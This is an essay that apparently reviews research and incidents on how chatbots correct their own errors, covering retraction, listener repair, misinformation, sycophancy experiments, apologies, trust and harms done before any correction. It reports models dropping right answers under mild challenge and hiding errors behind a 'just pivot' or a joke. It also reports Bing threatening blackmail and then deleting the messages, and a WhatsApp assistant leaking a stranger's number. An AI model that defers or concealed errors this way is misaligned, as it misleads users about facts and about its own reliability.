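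A company might prefer to annul a false statement, treating it as void from the start. When Michael Truell corrected Cursor's support bot, he said that its invented policy didn't exist, not that Cursor was ending it. This makes sense if the bot had no authority to make rules, just as a fake priest has no authority to marry people. But the customers couldn't have known that, and they had asked the bot because the company had put it there to answer them. Annulling the policy corrects the record but doesn't settle who is responsible for the bot's announcement.

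Caponetto says that when a journal retracts a plagiarised paper, it withdraws its own act of publishing the paper, and the author remains committed to the claims. A company could likewise withdraw a chatbot's reply from its service without having asserted what the reply said. The two cases are only partly alike, because a paper has an author who can still defend its claims or give them up. If a language model can't take on commitments, nobody is committed to what its reply said.

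The theories of retraction don't settle whether a model can take on commitments, which depends on what assertion requires. If a model can't take on commitments, it retracts nothing when it produces the sentence "I was wrong about that." Readers can still use the sentence as a sign that the earlier text is unreliable.

A correction in one conversation doesn't reach other users who received the same false statement. Kukla says that a speaker can't retract a claim to one person while still maintaining it to everyone else. But a chatbot does roughly that when it apologises to one user for an error and repeats it to the next. A public notice from the company could reach more of the affected users, if they read it.

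### When belief and commitment come apart

Even a valid retraction may not change anyone's mind. In one of Kukla's examples, someone says "I am hungry", a companion offers to stop for food, and the speaker replies that they aren't hungry at all. The companion will probably still believe the speaker is hungry.

Sometimes the listener is right to do so. Kukla also discusses Zane, an environmental scientist invented by the philosopher Matthew Vermaire. Zane announces that pollution from a paint factory killed the trout in a river. Later, when the company that owns the factory is considering him for a well-paid job, he retracts the claim. He no longer vouches for it, but anyone who knows about the job has as much reason as before to blame the factory, because Zane has given no new evidence about what killed the trout.

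Something similar can happen when a user keeps challenging a chatbot's correct answer until the chatbot apologises and changes it. The apology is evidence of how the chatbot responds to pressure, but only weak evidence that the answer was wrong. A user who trusts every retraction will end up with a false belief that the first reply hadn't caused, even though the correction was socially adequate.

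### What remains of a replaced word

A replaced word can affect a listener even when nobody doubts the correction. "Drop the ball" is complete, but "put the ball" also needs a location. Ferreira, Lau and Bailey (2004) used this difference in *Disfluencies, language comprehension, and Tree Adjoining Grammars* to test whether listeners discard a verb when the speaker replaces it.

*Prediction in the Processing of Repair Disfluencies*, by Lowder and Ferreira, summarises results in which listeners were less likely to accept "you should put, uh, drop the ball" as grammatical than the same sentence without the slip. Apparently, "put" had left them expecting to hear where the ball should go. They were also more willing to accept "you should drop, uh, put the ball", which is incomplete, than "you should put the ball". In both cases, their judgement shifted towards what would have been correct if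 the speaker had kept the abandoned verb.

Ferreira and her colleagues explain this by saying that listeners lay the new verb's structure over the old one without deleting the old one. If the two don't match exactly, parts of the old structure remain. Listeners could avoid this only by waiting to interpret a sentence until they knew which words the speaker would keep, but they interpret each word as they hear it.

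Lau and Ferreira (2005), in *Lingering effects of disfluent material on comprehension of garden path sentences*, tested this idea with sentences that mislead the listener at first, such as "The little girl selected for the role celebrated with her parents and friends." Most people initially take "selected" to mean that the girl selected something, then have to reinterpret it as "who was selected". "Chosen" doesn't allow this mistake, because the past tense would be "chose".

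The researchers made two versions with a slip, "chosen, uh, selected" and "picked, uh, selected". "Picked" is as misleading as "selected". After the correction the two sentences are identical, so a listener who had completely discarded the first verb would find them equally hard. Forty-two students heard sentences like these and judged whether each was grammatical, with instructions not to count a corrected slip as an error. They accepted the version with "chosen" slightly more often. The difference may have been small because they accepted about 90% of the test sentences, which left little room for improvement.

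In a second experiment, with 25 students, the abandoned verb suggested the wrong meaning. The sentence now began "The little girl chosen, uh, selected the right answer", in which the girl does the selecting, but "chosen" suggests that someone chose her. Listeners accepted this version 13% less often than the one with "picked", even though the corrected wording was again the same and caused no difficulty without the slip.

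Some listeners may have misremembered the sentence when they judged it, recalling "chosen" instead of "selected". Lau and Ferreira think this unlikely but can't rule it out. In that case the abandoned verb would have affected listeners' memory of the sentence rather than their first interpretation, but its effect would still have lasted beyond the correction. The slips were also scripted, and speakers rarely replace one verb with another. In a large collection of telephone conversations, such replacements made up 0.7% of all hesitations, repetitions and corrections.

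These experiments measured whether sentences sounded grammatical, not what listeners believed. Someone who finds "chosen, uh, selected" odd still knows that the girl selected the right answer. The results are therefore better evidence of how correction works than of any harm it does. They show that the first word can still affect listeners who hear the replacement, understand it and follow an instruction to ignore the slip.

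### Errors that help the listener

In Brennan and Schober's (2001) *How Listeners Compensate for Disfluencies in Spontaneous Speech*, people followed spoken instructions to select objects. According to Lau and Ferreira, listeners recovered more easily from "Move to the yel- purple square" than from an instruction in which the speaker finished the word "yellow". They made more mistakes when they heard more misleading material.

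A longer gap before the right word also helped if the speaker filled it with something like "uh". Listeners may use the extra time to cancel the wrong colour, or the "uh" may be a better signal that a correction is coming. Lau and Ferreira note that the results fit both explanations. Either way, the speaker helps the listener by stopping at once and making the interruption obvious, which a chatbot doesn't do if it streams its text and finishes a faulty sentence before correcting it.

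The wrong word can also give listeners a clue to the right one. Lowder and Ferreira tracked the eye movements of 28 students who looked at four pictures while listening to a sentence. In one trial the pictures showed salt, pepper, ketchup and milk, and the speaker said "the chef reached for some salt uh I mean some ketchup". During "uh I mean", before the speaker named anything else, listeners tended to look at the pepper. They looked at it less when the speaker said "some salt and also some ketchup", so the link between salt and pepper can't be the only reason they looked.

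The phrase "uh I mean" lasted longer than "and also", which gave listeners more time to look around. Lowder and Ferreira still found a difference when they compared equal stretches of time, and they got the same result in a second experiment with new recordings. Listeners also behaved much the same way when they heard "not some salt but rather some ketchup". This suggests they take "uh I mean" as a sign that "salt" is wrong and start to consider what the speaker might have meant instead.

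When the prediction is right, the listener is ready for the correction as it arrives. Ten of the other sentences had repairs that were easy to guess, such as "gum uh I mean mints", and listeners' eyes moved quickly to the mints. If the speaker had silently replaced "gum", listeners would not have had this clue, but they also would not have needed it.

With the ketchup, the listeners' prediction was wrong, so they had considered the salt that the speaker took back and the pepper that nobody had mentioned, as well as the ketchup. This does no harm in a sentence about seasoning, but more delicate cases resemble the courtroom example, in which listeners could work out "cop" from a vowel. If a chatbot begins "Your essay is bor-" and changes this to "could be livelier", the student is likely to complete the first word, and the effort of guessing it may make the criticism more memorable.

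### Corrected information that people still use

False information can influence people long after they have read and understood a correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet there had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and another corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. When people later answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions, many still drew on the paint and the gas.

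People who read the correction straight after the false message relied on the paint and gas as much as those who read it later, after more time to build on the mistake. This is surprising if the difficulty is finding everything that depended on the false claim, as it is when Shannon replans her trip, because an early correction should leave less to find. The result doesn't refute the replay model, which describes what people should treat as agreed after a retraction, but their memories evidently don't work that way.

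Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the paint and gas when they also learned of evidence for arson than when they read only a denial. A denial alone leaves the fire without a cause, and people seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none. The false information also had little influence when it was mentioned in passing and didn't help to explain the fire.

Later research suggests that misinformation keeps a small influence, on average, after it is corrected. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020). The remaining influence corresponded to a correlation of about 0.05, where zero would mean that none remained. Corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, had reached people several times,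 or was corrected after a delay. They worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's existing views and came from the source of the original error.

That last finding is encouraging for chatbot self-correction, but these studies mostly used short written reports about events that didn't concern the participants. A chatbot's users may have asked for the information, may care a great deal about it, and can ask what went wrong. Whether they accept a correction may also depend on how reliable they think the chatbot is, and its admission of error could change that.

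*Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation* (2017), by Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky, complicates Simpson's suggestion that denying a rumour helps to keep it alive. It found that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim than when they avoided it, perhaps because people could see exactly which belief to change. The experiment measured how people reasoned about events, so the result might not hold for an unpleasant association with a person. But for factual errors, it suggests that saying "I said the meeting was on Tuesday, but it is on Thursday" works better than giving only the new day.

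Small's case had several of the features that make corrections weak. The chatbot had repeated its story for weeks before it first apologized. It then told her "That's actually not true," but didn't explain why it had described a woman, a beach and a time in such detail. Rereading the conversations after the second meeting may have given her that explanation.

A replacement explanation can be satisfying even if it is false. ChatGPT's excuse about the Acer link gave the user a neat reason to stop trusting the link. A user who accepted the excuse would have discarded the wrong address as readily as someone who heard the truth, but would have had more confidence in the next address.

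## Correcting a reply after it has been delivered

Once a chatbot has finished a reply, it usually produces nothing more until the user writes again. Hannah could change "paintings" to "frames" after only an "Mm hm", but a user who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to send a chatbot even that. People may also object less to a chatbot than to another person. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. Some errors probably stay uncorrected because no user asks for a correction. When a user does ask, the result depends heavily on the model.

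### "Are you sure?"

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,511 maths word problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. In one of the unanswerable problems, a girl lays out 16 rows of crayons with minus six in each. The researchers tried three separate follow-ups to each reply. They asked "Are you sure?", asked the same question but named the model's answer, or suggested a false answer with "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it wasn't the right answer to any of the problems. These follow-ups grow more specific, much as "huh?", a repeated word and "you mean...?" do between people.

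The table gives the results for the answerable problems. The ranges cover the three follow-ups.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

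GPT-4o was stubborn. It kept more than 70% of its wrong answers, and most of the others turned into different wrong answers. The DeepSeek model had the opposite problem. It corrected about 62% of its errors or more, but after "Are you sure?" it kept only 56.6% of its right answers. By the break-even formula, with $a = 0.95$, $b = 0.434$ and $m \approx 0.62$, its accuracy after the question was

$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.434) + 0.05 \times 0.62 \approx 0.57.$$

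A polite three-word prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 95% to about 57%. To break even, the model could have lost only about 3% of its right answers. Oddly, it kept more of them (69.1%) when the researchers suggested a wrong answer, 36, so it didn't need to be offered another answer to abandon a right one.

The exact size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. An appendix gives DeepSeek's average accuracy after the follow-ups as 37%, which doesn't match the rates in the main text. The scoring also counted any reply without a marked numerical answer as wrong, so some of the drop may be due to formatting errors.

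On the unanswerable problems, DeepSeek's readiness to change its answers helped. It recognised only 18% of them as unanswerable at first and an average of 54% after the follow-ups, while GPT-4o went from 41% to 40%. Challenging a model like DeepSeek helps when its first replies are mostly wrong, but a user who has to ask "Are you sure?" seldom knows whether they are. Firmness on one kind of question also does not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its right answers on the answerable problems but answered 36 to 1,127 of the unanswerable ones.

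### What a changed answer is worth as evidence

A user who sees a model change its answer will naturally conclude that the first one was wrong. How far the change supports that conclusion depends on how readily the model would have changed a right answer. Let $c$ be the chance that it changes a wrong answer when challenged, whether to the right answer or to another wrong one. With $a$ and $b$ as before, Bayes' rule gives

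$$P(\text{first answer wrong} \mid \text{answer changed}) = \frac{(1-a)\,c}{(1-a)\,c + a\,b}.$$

If the model backs down after every challenge, $b$ and $c$ are both 1 and the right-hand side equals $1-a$, the chance of an error before anyone objected. The user learns nothing about whether the reply was wrong, because the model would have backed down either way.

DeepSeek came close to this. It changed at least 62% of its wrong answers, so $c$ lies between 0.62 and 1. If it changes its answer after "Are you sure?", the chance that the first answer was wrong rises from 5% to between 7% and 11%. About nine times in ten, the user would do better to keep the original answer. A change by GPT-4o is much stronger evidence of an error. It changed about 28% of its wrong answers and less than 1% of its right ones, so a change raises the chance that the first answer was wrong from 3% to a little over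 half. But users seldom see this evidence, because GPT-4o usually repeats its wrong answers.

Some successors to these models respond to an objection by redoing the work. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven newer models about 760,000 times. They compared the models' answers after a user objected with their answers when the objection was deleted and the model was asked again. They also tested six of the models on arithmetic by having them track two counters through several rounds of a small program.

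On that test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user fairly confidently stated the opposite answer and by 65 points when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Written calculations appeared in 15% of its replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil objections. Most replies that recalculated ended up right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly just switched answers. When the user stated the opposite answer, 98% of its replies without written work switched, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only how often each model changed its answer would not have distinguished Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's deference to the user.

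Recalculating doesn't help with a question of tact or morals. Huang and Zhang also asked models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories, and the effect of an objection depended heavily on its form. An opposing opinion made GPT-5-mini 38 points more likely to reverse its verdict, while a mild challenge that named no verdict added only 5. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Models changed their verdicts most readily on stories where their answers had varied when they were asked repeatedly. The objections hardly affected Claude Opus 5. With the other models, a user who asks whether a message was unkind and then argues with the answer may get back their own opinion, especially in a close case.

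Making models more reluctant to change their answers is a poor remedy. In an experiment in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models saw other models' answers and could then revise their own. Asking them to reflect before revising cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the other models were wrong, but it also cut useful changes from 52.7% to 33.4% when all the other models were right.

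### Objecting without knowing the answer

A user who says "I think that's wrong" doesn't tell the model what would be right. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested how much this matters by separating a user's stance from any answer the user supplies. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered 81 trivia questions incorrectly and repeated its answers when asked once more. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. Allowing the model to abstain also produced no right answers. It then abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had been getting right.

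Telling the model the right answer fixed between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. But a plausible wrong answer from the user also displaced many right ones, so the model was largely adopting whatever it was given. The users who most need this correction can't make it, because they don't know the answer. Looking things up worked better than arguing. A retrieved sentence that contained the answer fixed 67–76% of persistent errors, while a sentence without the answer fixed at most 12%, or 16% by another way of scoring. Tran tested small models on questions with short factual answers, but the result fits the self-correction experiments, where models also did best with outside evidence.

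Even a justified objection may not identify which of the model's earlier steps was wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that takes this to mean before 6 p.m. Several questions later, the assistant proposes a flight, which the user rejects. The rejection rules out that flight but doesn't reveal whether the assistant misunderstood the time, the airport or the budget.

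Their system, Loci, works backwards from the rejection. For every option $x$ it estimates the probability $p(x)$ that this is what the user wants. It then gives each earlier interpretation $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_x p(x)\,\big[1 - \ell_i(x)\big],$$

where $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the interpretation allows $x$ and 0 if it rules $x$ out. The score is the probability that the interpretation excluded what the user wanted. Suppose that, after the rejection, evening flights have a combined probability of 0.7 and flights with a stopover 0.1. "Before 6 p.m." then scores 0.7 and "direct flights only" scores 0.1. Loci drops an interpretation with a very high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and keeps the rest.

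This cut the extra turns needed to recover by 46–79% in four kinds of conversation, compared with the best alternative the researchers tried. It helps an assistant in roughly the way that replaying the conversation helped Shannon and Albert, who dropped the rain and kept the blue umbrella.

### Correcting words that are already on the screen

Some systems deliberately show words before a capable model has processed them. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for smartwatches and smart glasses, which are too weak to run an ordinary language model and have to wait for a remote one. A tiny model on the device, with 8 to 30 million parameters, writes the first four to eight words of the reply. On a test board, it produced four words in 55 milliseconds. People read about four words a second, so a large remote model can have the rest ready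 by the time they finish the opening.

The large model has to continue from the tiny model's opening. When it can't, it has to correct words that the user has probably read. It made such corrections in 3.7% of replies with a four-word opening, 8.4% with eight words and 16.4% with sixteen. These rates exclude any errors that the large model left uncorrected.

Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of making the correction. The tiny model was asked what TFLite Micro is and began its reply with "TFLite Micro is a company that specializes in". TFLite Micro is actually software for running machine learning on very small devices.

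- The explicit version started a new line with "Correction:" and said that TFLite Micro is not a company.
- The natural version broke off with "Wait, that's not right" and then said what it is.
- The humorous version finished the false sentence with an invented line of business, sensors for interplanetary spacecraft, and added "just kidding, my imagination took a joyride."

Fifteen people each ranked the three versions for ten questions. They liked the natural one best and the humorous one nearly as well, and strongly preferred both to the explicit correction.

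The instructions behind the popular versions show how this preference could mislead users. For natural recovery, Cheng and colleagues told the large model to avoid words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" and not to explain the mistake ("Just pivot"). A user who follows such a pivot gets the right answer but may not realise that the opening was false. For humorous recovery, the researchers told the model to treat the error as a deliberate detour. The error was not deliberate, and a user who believes it was won't learn how often the device starts a sentence with a made-up fact.

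A correction can admit the error and still be pleasant. The natural reply about TFLite Micro didn't follow its instructions, because it said "that's not right", which is as plain as "Correction:", but it still sounds like something a person would say. The explicit versions may also have done badly for other reasons. When the tiny model misread a question about the age of Seattle's Space Needle as one about size, the explicit correction was that its age "is determined by its construction date", which is true but unhelpful.

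The study had only fifteen participants, all unpaid volunteers from the researchers' institution and the surrounding area. They judged only which version they preferred, and the study did not test what they believed afterwards, so it is evidence only of social adequacy. Humour may not suit serious errors. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan to test this with a simulated warehouse robot. They expect a joke to restore more trust than a plain apology after a small error, but to do no better, or even worse, after a serious one.

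### Apology as an exchange

In *Relations in Public* (1971), Goffman described apologies as part of a remedial exchange. The offender offers a remedy, such as "sorry", and the offended person grants relief, such as "that's all right". The offender may then thank them, and both can carry on. In Goffman's account, apologising splits a person into a part that is to blame and a part that sides with the broken rule. A full apology also commits the speaker to doing better and may include an offer to make amends.

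The exchange is complete once the offended person accepts the apology, even if nobody has checked the facts. A chatbot can apologise perfectly, so a user can reply "no problem" while the error is still uncorrected. It is harder for a chatbot to commit to doing better, because apologising to one user doesn't stop the model from repeating the error to the next.

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) draws on a more demanding standard from the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of an ideal apology. Several concern its content, such as saying what happened, accepting responsibility and naming the harm. Others concern the person apologising, who should be sincere and feel something like guilt. Ashktorab and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot can apologise. For their purposes, it was enough that the same words would count as an apology if they came from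 a sincere person.

The 162 participants saw conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice pointed it out. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a restaurant booking. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving, and in a third, it cited an article that didn't exist. Participants chose one apology from each pair they were shown. A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and the fix. An explanatory one also gave a cause for the mistake, and an empathic one mentioned how the mistake might have affected Alice.

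Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies and liked rote ones least. For the sexist career advice, though, they preferred empathetic apologies. Blaming the training data could sound like an excuse, and about 12% of people who rejected an explanatory apology gave a reason like this. For the invented article, people didn't reliably prefer any one style.

The example of the invented article also shows how an apology can satisfy a user without teaching them anything. In the explanatory version, the chatbot says that it generates text from patterns without checking it in real time, and then recommends another article. The explanation gives Alice good reason to look up the second article before using it, but in every version she gives the reply the researchers scripted for her: "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!"

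### Trust after one error and after several

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, measured belief and trust separately. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly bot that talked about food and hobbies and then made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew, a third from a web page and a third from another chatbot, Dr. Kerry.

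Belief in the false claim fell by about the same amount whichever source corrected it: 2.79 points on a seven-point scale for Drew, 2.61 for the web page and 3.00 for Dr. Kerry. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.76 and 4.79 in the other groups, and rated its expertise about 0.8 points higher. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility. Their comparison shows only that Drew was more credible when it corrected itself than when another source corrected it, because no group talked to a Drew that made no mistake and the researchers didn't measure trust before the error came to light.

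Some of the trust rested on a misunderstanding. One participant said of Drew's correction that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong," but the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction. The correction improved the participant's understanding of spinach while leaving them with a false belief about the chatbot. Developers could even profit from this kind of misunderstanding. Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people thought agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that made none.

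Drew made only one mistake. Research on repeated errors, most of it on robots, is less encouraging. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports their finding that none of these fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three violations. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cautions that the errors in this experiment may have followed one another too quickly for trust to recover. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), people lose more trust when a robot breaks a promise to improve than when it has used a simpler repair.

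*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment with construction-style tasks in which a robot's apology only partly restored trust. The apology improved people's view of how the robot communicated more than their view of its competence. People became less willing to give the robot another task after as few as two errors. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that apologies work better when the robot's performance also visibly improves.

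These studies treat lost trust as damage to repair, but users are sometimes right to lose some trust. The user who received two wrong Acer links would have been unwise to trust a third as much as the first. A correction that restored full trust after several failures would succeed socially but leave the user overestimating the chatbot. Robots' mistakes are also easier to notice than a chatbot's. A person knows at once when a robot drops a box, but a chatbot's user may notice only one of five errors.

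### What a correction should contain

Suppose the chatbot had told Alice that her restaurant booking was at 3 p.m. and had also suggested a taxi. A good correction might read: "I said 3 p.m., but your table is at 6 p.m. New York time. I gave you the time in California. The 2:30 taxi I suggested would be three hours early, so you'll want one for 5:30 instead. Sorry about the mix-up."

The message includes both the false claim and the true one, so Alice knows which belief to drop. The smooth pivot that Cheng and colleagues asked for includes only the true claim.

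The correction gives a cause, which participants in Ashktorab's study valued, and this helps Alice judge the other times the chatbot gave her. A model should give a cause only if the conversation or a tool's output supports it, as the booking record would here. If the model has no such record, "I don't know why I gave you that link" is better than "since I last checked".

The taxi matters because other advice depended on the error. Alice could work out what else is affected herself, but the chatbot already has the conversation and can check it for her. If it can't tell, it can ask her.

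If a reply gave the wrong time, "Sorry about the mix-up" is enough. An apology for sexist career advice should acknowledge what was wrong with the advice, without blaming the training data. An apology should include a promise that the mistake won't happen again only if something has changed to make that likely.

When the user questions a correct answer, the model should keep the answer and show how it got there. Lachenmaier and colleagues used a problem about the number of magazines on ten shelves with 46 on each, followed by a question about whether the model is sure that it's 460. The model can reply, "Yes, ten shelves of 46 make 460", which answers the doubt without giving in to it or taking offence. If the model can't check, it can say that the user may be right, that it has no new evidence either way, and where to find out. This is less satisfying than an apology and a new answer, but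 it doesn't present the user's doubt as something the model discovered.

All of this has to reach Alice while she can still use it. If she has already paid for the taxi, the most useful sentence would explain how to change the booking.

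## Harm that is complete on delivery

Alice can still change a taxi booking, but in other cases most of the damage is done before anyone can send a correction. This can happen with dangerous instructions, private facts, hurtful words, advice that people follow at once and actions by software agents. In these cases, the third premise of the argument for substitution, that a correction cancels what the faulty version did, is false however quick and polite the correction is, although a later message can usually still help.

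### Facts that nobody can unlearn

Suppose a chatbot gives someone workable instructions for making a weapon, then adds that it should not have answered. The second message withdraws any approval the first implied, but the person can still use the instructions without approval. Correcting a mistake in the instructions could even make things worse by helping the person succeed.

In a New York Times column quoted by Townhall, Kevin Roose says that Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote to him in early 2023 about wanting to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear access codes. A safety filter then appeared to delete the message. The message contained nothing usable, but if it had included a real method, Roose would have had time to read some of it before it disappeared.

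Stopping partway can still help when the instructions have many steps, since a reply that ends after two sentences may leave out an essential one. The company can also block the user's account and change the model before it gives anyone else the same answer, but neither measure removes what the user has already learned or copied.

When a reply reveals private facts, the person harmed is often outside the conversation. Barry Smethurst asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for a rail company's helpline number. According to The Guardian's *‘It’s terrifying’: WhatsApp AI helper mistakenly shares user’s number* (2025), the assistant gave him a stranger's mobile number and then tried to change the subject. An apology to Smethurst would not have reached the number's owner, who had taken no part in the conversation.

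A correction could have told Smethurst that this was a private number and not the helpline. That would have corrected his belief about the helpline, but it would also have confirmed that he had a stranger's number. Retraction doesn't undo that disclosure, because it only tells the listener that the speaker no longer stands behind a claim, and Smethurst would still have had a real person's number.

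The chatbot can still ask the recipient to delete the number, and the company can warn its owner, who may want to change it. Asking would probably have been enough with Smethurst, who had only wanted a helpline, but it would be useless with someone who had gone looking for the number. Researchers at the University of Washington are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others, and MIT Technology Review has covered their work (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026). A person can change a phone number or, with much more difficulty, move house, but can't replace a medical history.

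### Words that wound

Bing also insulted Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press technology reporter who was testing it. GBH (2023) reports that the chatbot called him ugly, short and overweight, among other things, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien knew that it could not think or feel, but its hostility still shocked him.

When a person insults someone, the words suggest what that person really thinks, so a good apology has to address that opinion as well as the words. O'Brien knew before he read Bing's insults that no such opinion lay behind them, and they hurt him anyway. A correction could not have given him a more reassuring explanation than that. He might still have welcomed an apology as an acknowledgement that nobody should be spoken to like that.

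Far more is at stake when the reader is thinking about suicide. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to take her own life (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). CBS News headlined its report on the daughter *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and they don't establish how much the chatbot's words contributed to either death.

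A correction can matter a great deal while the person is still reading. The chatbot can say plainly that its earlier message was wrong and urge the person to contact a crisis line or someone they trust. But a person in crisis may not write again, so the chatbot may never be able to send the correction. After a death, a company can only answer to the family and change the system for other users.

### Replies that vanish

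TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that Bing sent Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, a series of threats, including "I can blackmail you" and "I can ruin you", and then deleted its messages, as it did with Roose. Lazar had recorded his screen, so he could show other people what the chatbot had written.

In January 2025, users noticed something similar in DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) describes a test that asked about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. DeepSeek named the picture as "Tank Man" and had reached the words "during the Tiananmen" when a new message replaced the answer: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Fortune (2025) reports that when asked about the Uyghur minority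 in Xinjiang, DeepSeek wrote whole paragraphs about human rights violations before the same message replaced them.

The deletions could also remove text that nobody was likely to object to. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a request to DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. DeepSeek named several scientists, but as soon as it began to write "Liu", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, the whole list vanished.

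Deleting a message without explanation does not retract it, because the deletion doesn't acknowledge the statement it removes. Lazar could not tell whether the chatbot had withdrawn its threat or merely hidden it. Any DeepSeek users who took the deletion as a sign of error would have doubted something true.

Deleting a reply is not an apology for it either. Seconds after answering, DeepSeek deleted its answer and said sorry for not answering. In Roose's case, Bing replaced its text with a generic error message that did not mention what had been deleted. Deletion also removes the user's evidence. Without his recording, Lazar would have had only his word that a search engine had threatened to blackmail him.

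Removing text from the screen does help, because few people could memorise a phone number or a long procedure in the second or two before it vanished, and anyone who opened the conversation later would not see it. A company can keep these benefits and still be honest by leaving a notice in place of the text. The notice to Lazar might have read: "We removed a threat that the chatbot made against you. It should not have made it, and we have kept a copy in case you want to complain." If Microsoft had held the text back until the filter had checked it, as a backtracking token requires, Lazar would not have seen the threat or needed a notice.

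### Advice that people follow at once

Bad advice often does no harm until someone acts on it, so there may be minutes or months in which to correct it. Jake Moffatt's case shows how that time can run out in stages. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. In fact, Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

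According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt relied on the chatbot and immediately booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98, leaving the next day. On November 16, still relying on the chatbot, Moffatt booked a return flight for C$845.38. A correction on November 14 would have come too late for the first ticket but in time for the second. None came until after both flights. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

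The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not cover requests made after travel. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer there. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal in British Columbia, replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He also rejected what he took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, calling this "a remarkable submission".

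The true statement was only a click away from the false one, but it didn't undo the harm because Moffatt had no reason to look for it. A correction has to reach the person who was misled. Users can't tell which statement is wrong from a warning at the bottom of the screen that the chatbot can make mistakes.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The award worked fairly well as a later correction, since most of what Moffatt had lost was money. But it took 15 months and a legal claim, and it could not give Moffatt back the choice of whether to fly at full price. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) sees the decision as an incremental development of the law, which had previously focused on automated tools with pre-programmed responses.

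Advice can also cause harm gradually. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet and then spent three months using sodium bromide, which is toxic, instead of table salt. He arrived at an emergency department believing his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. He recovered and was still well without medication two weeks after his discharge.

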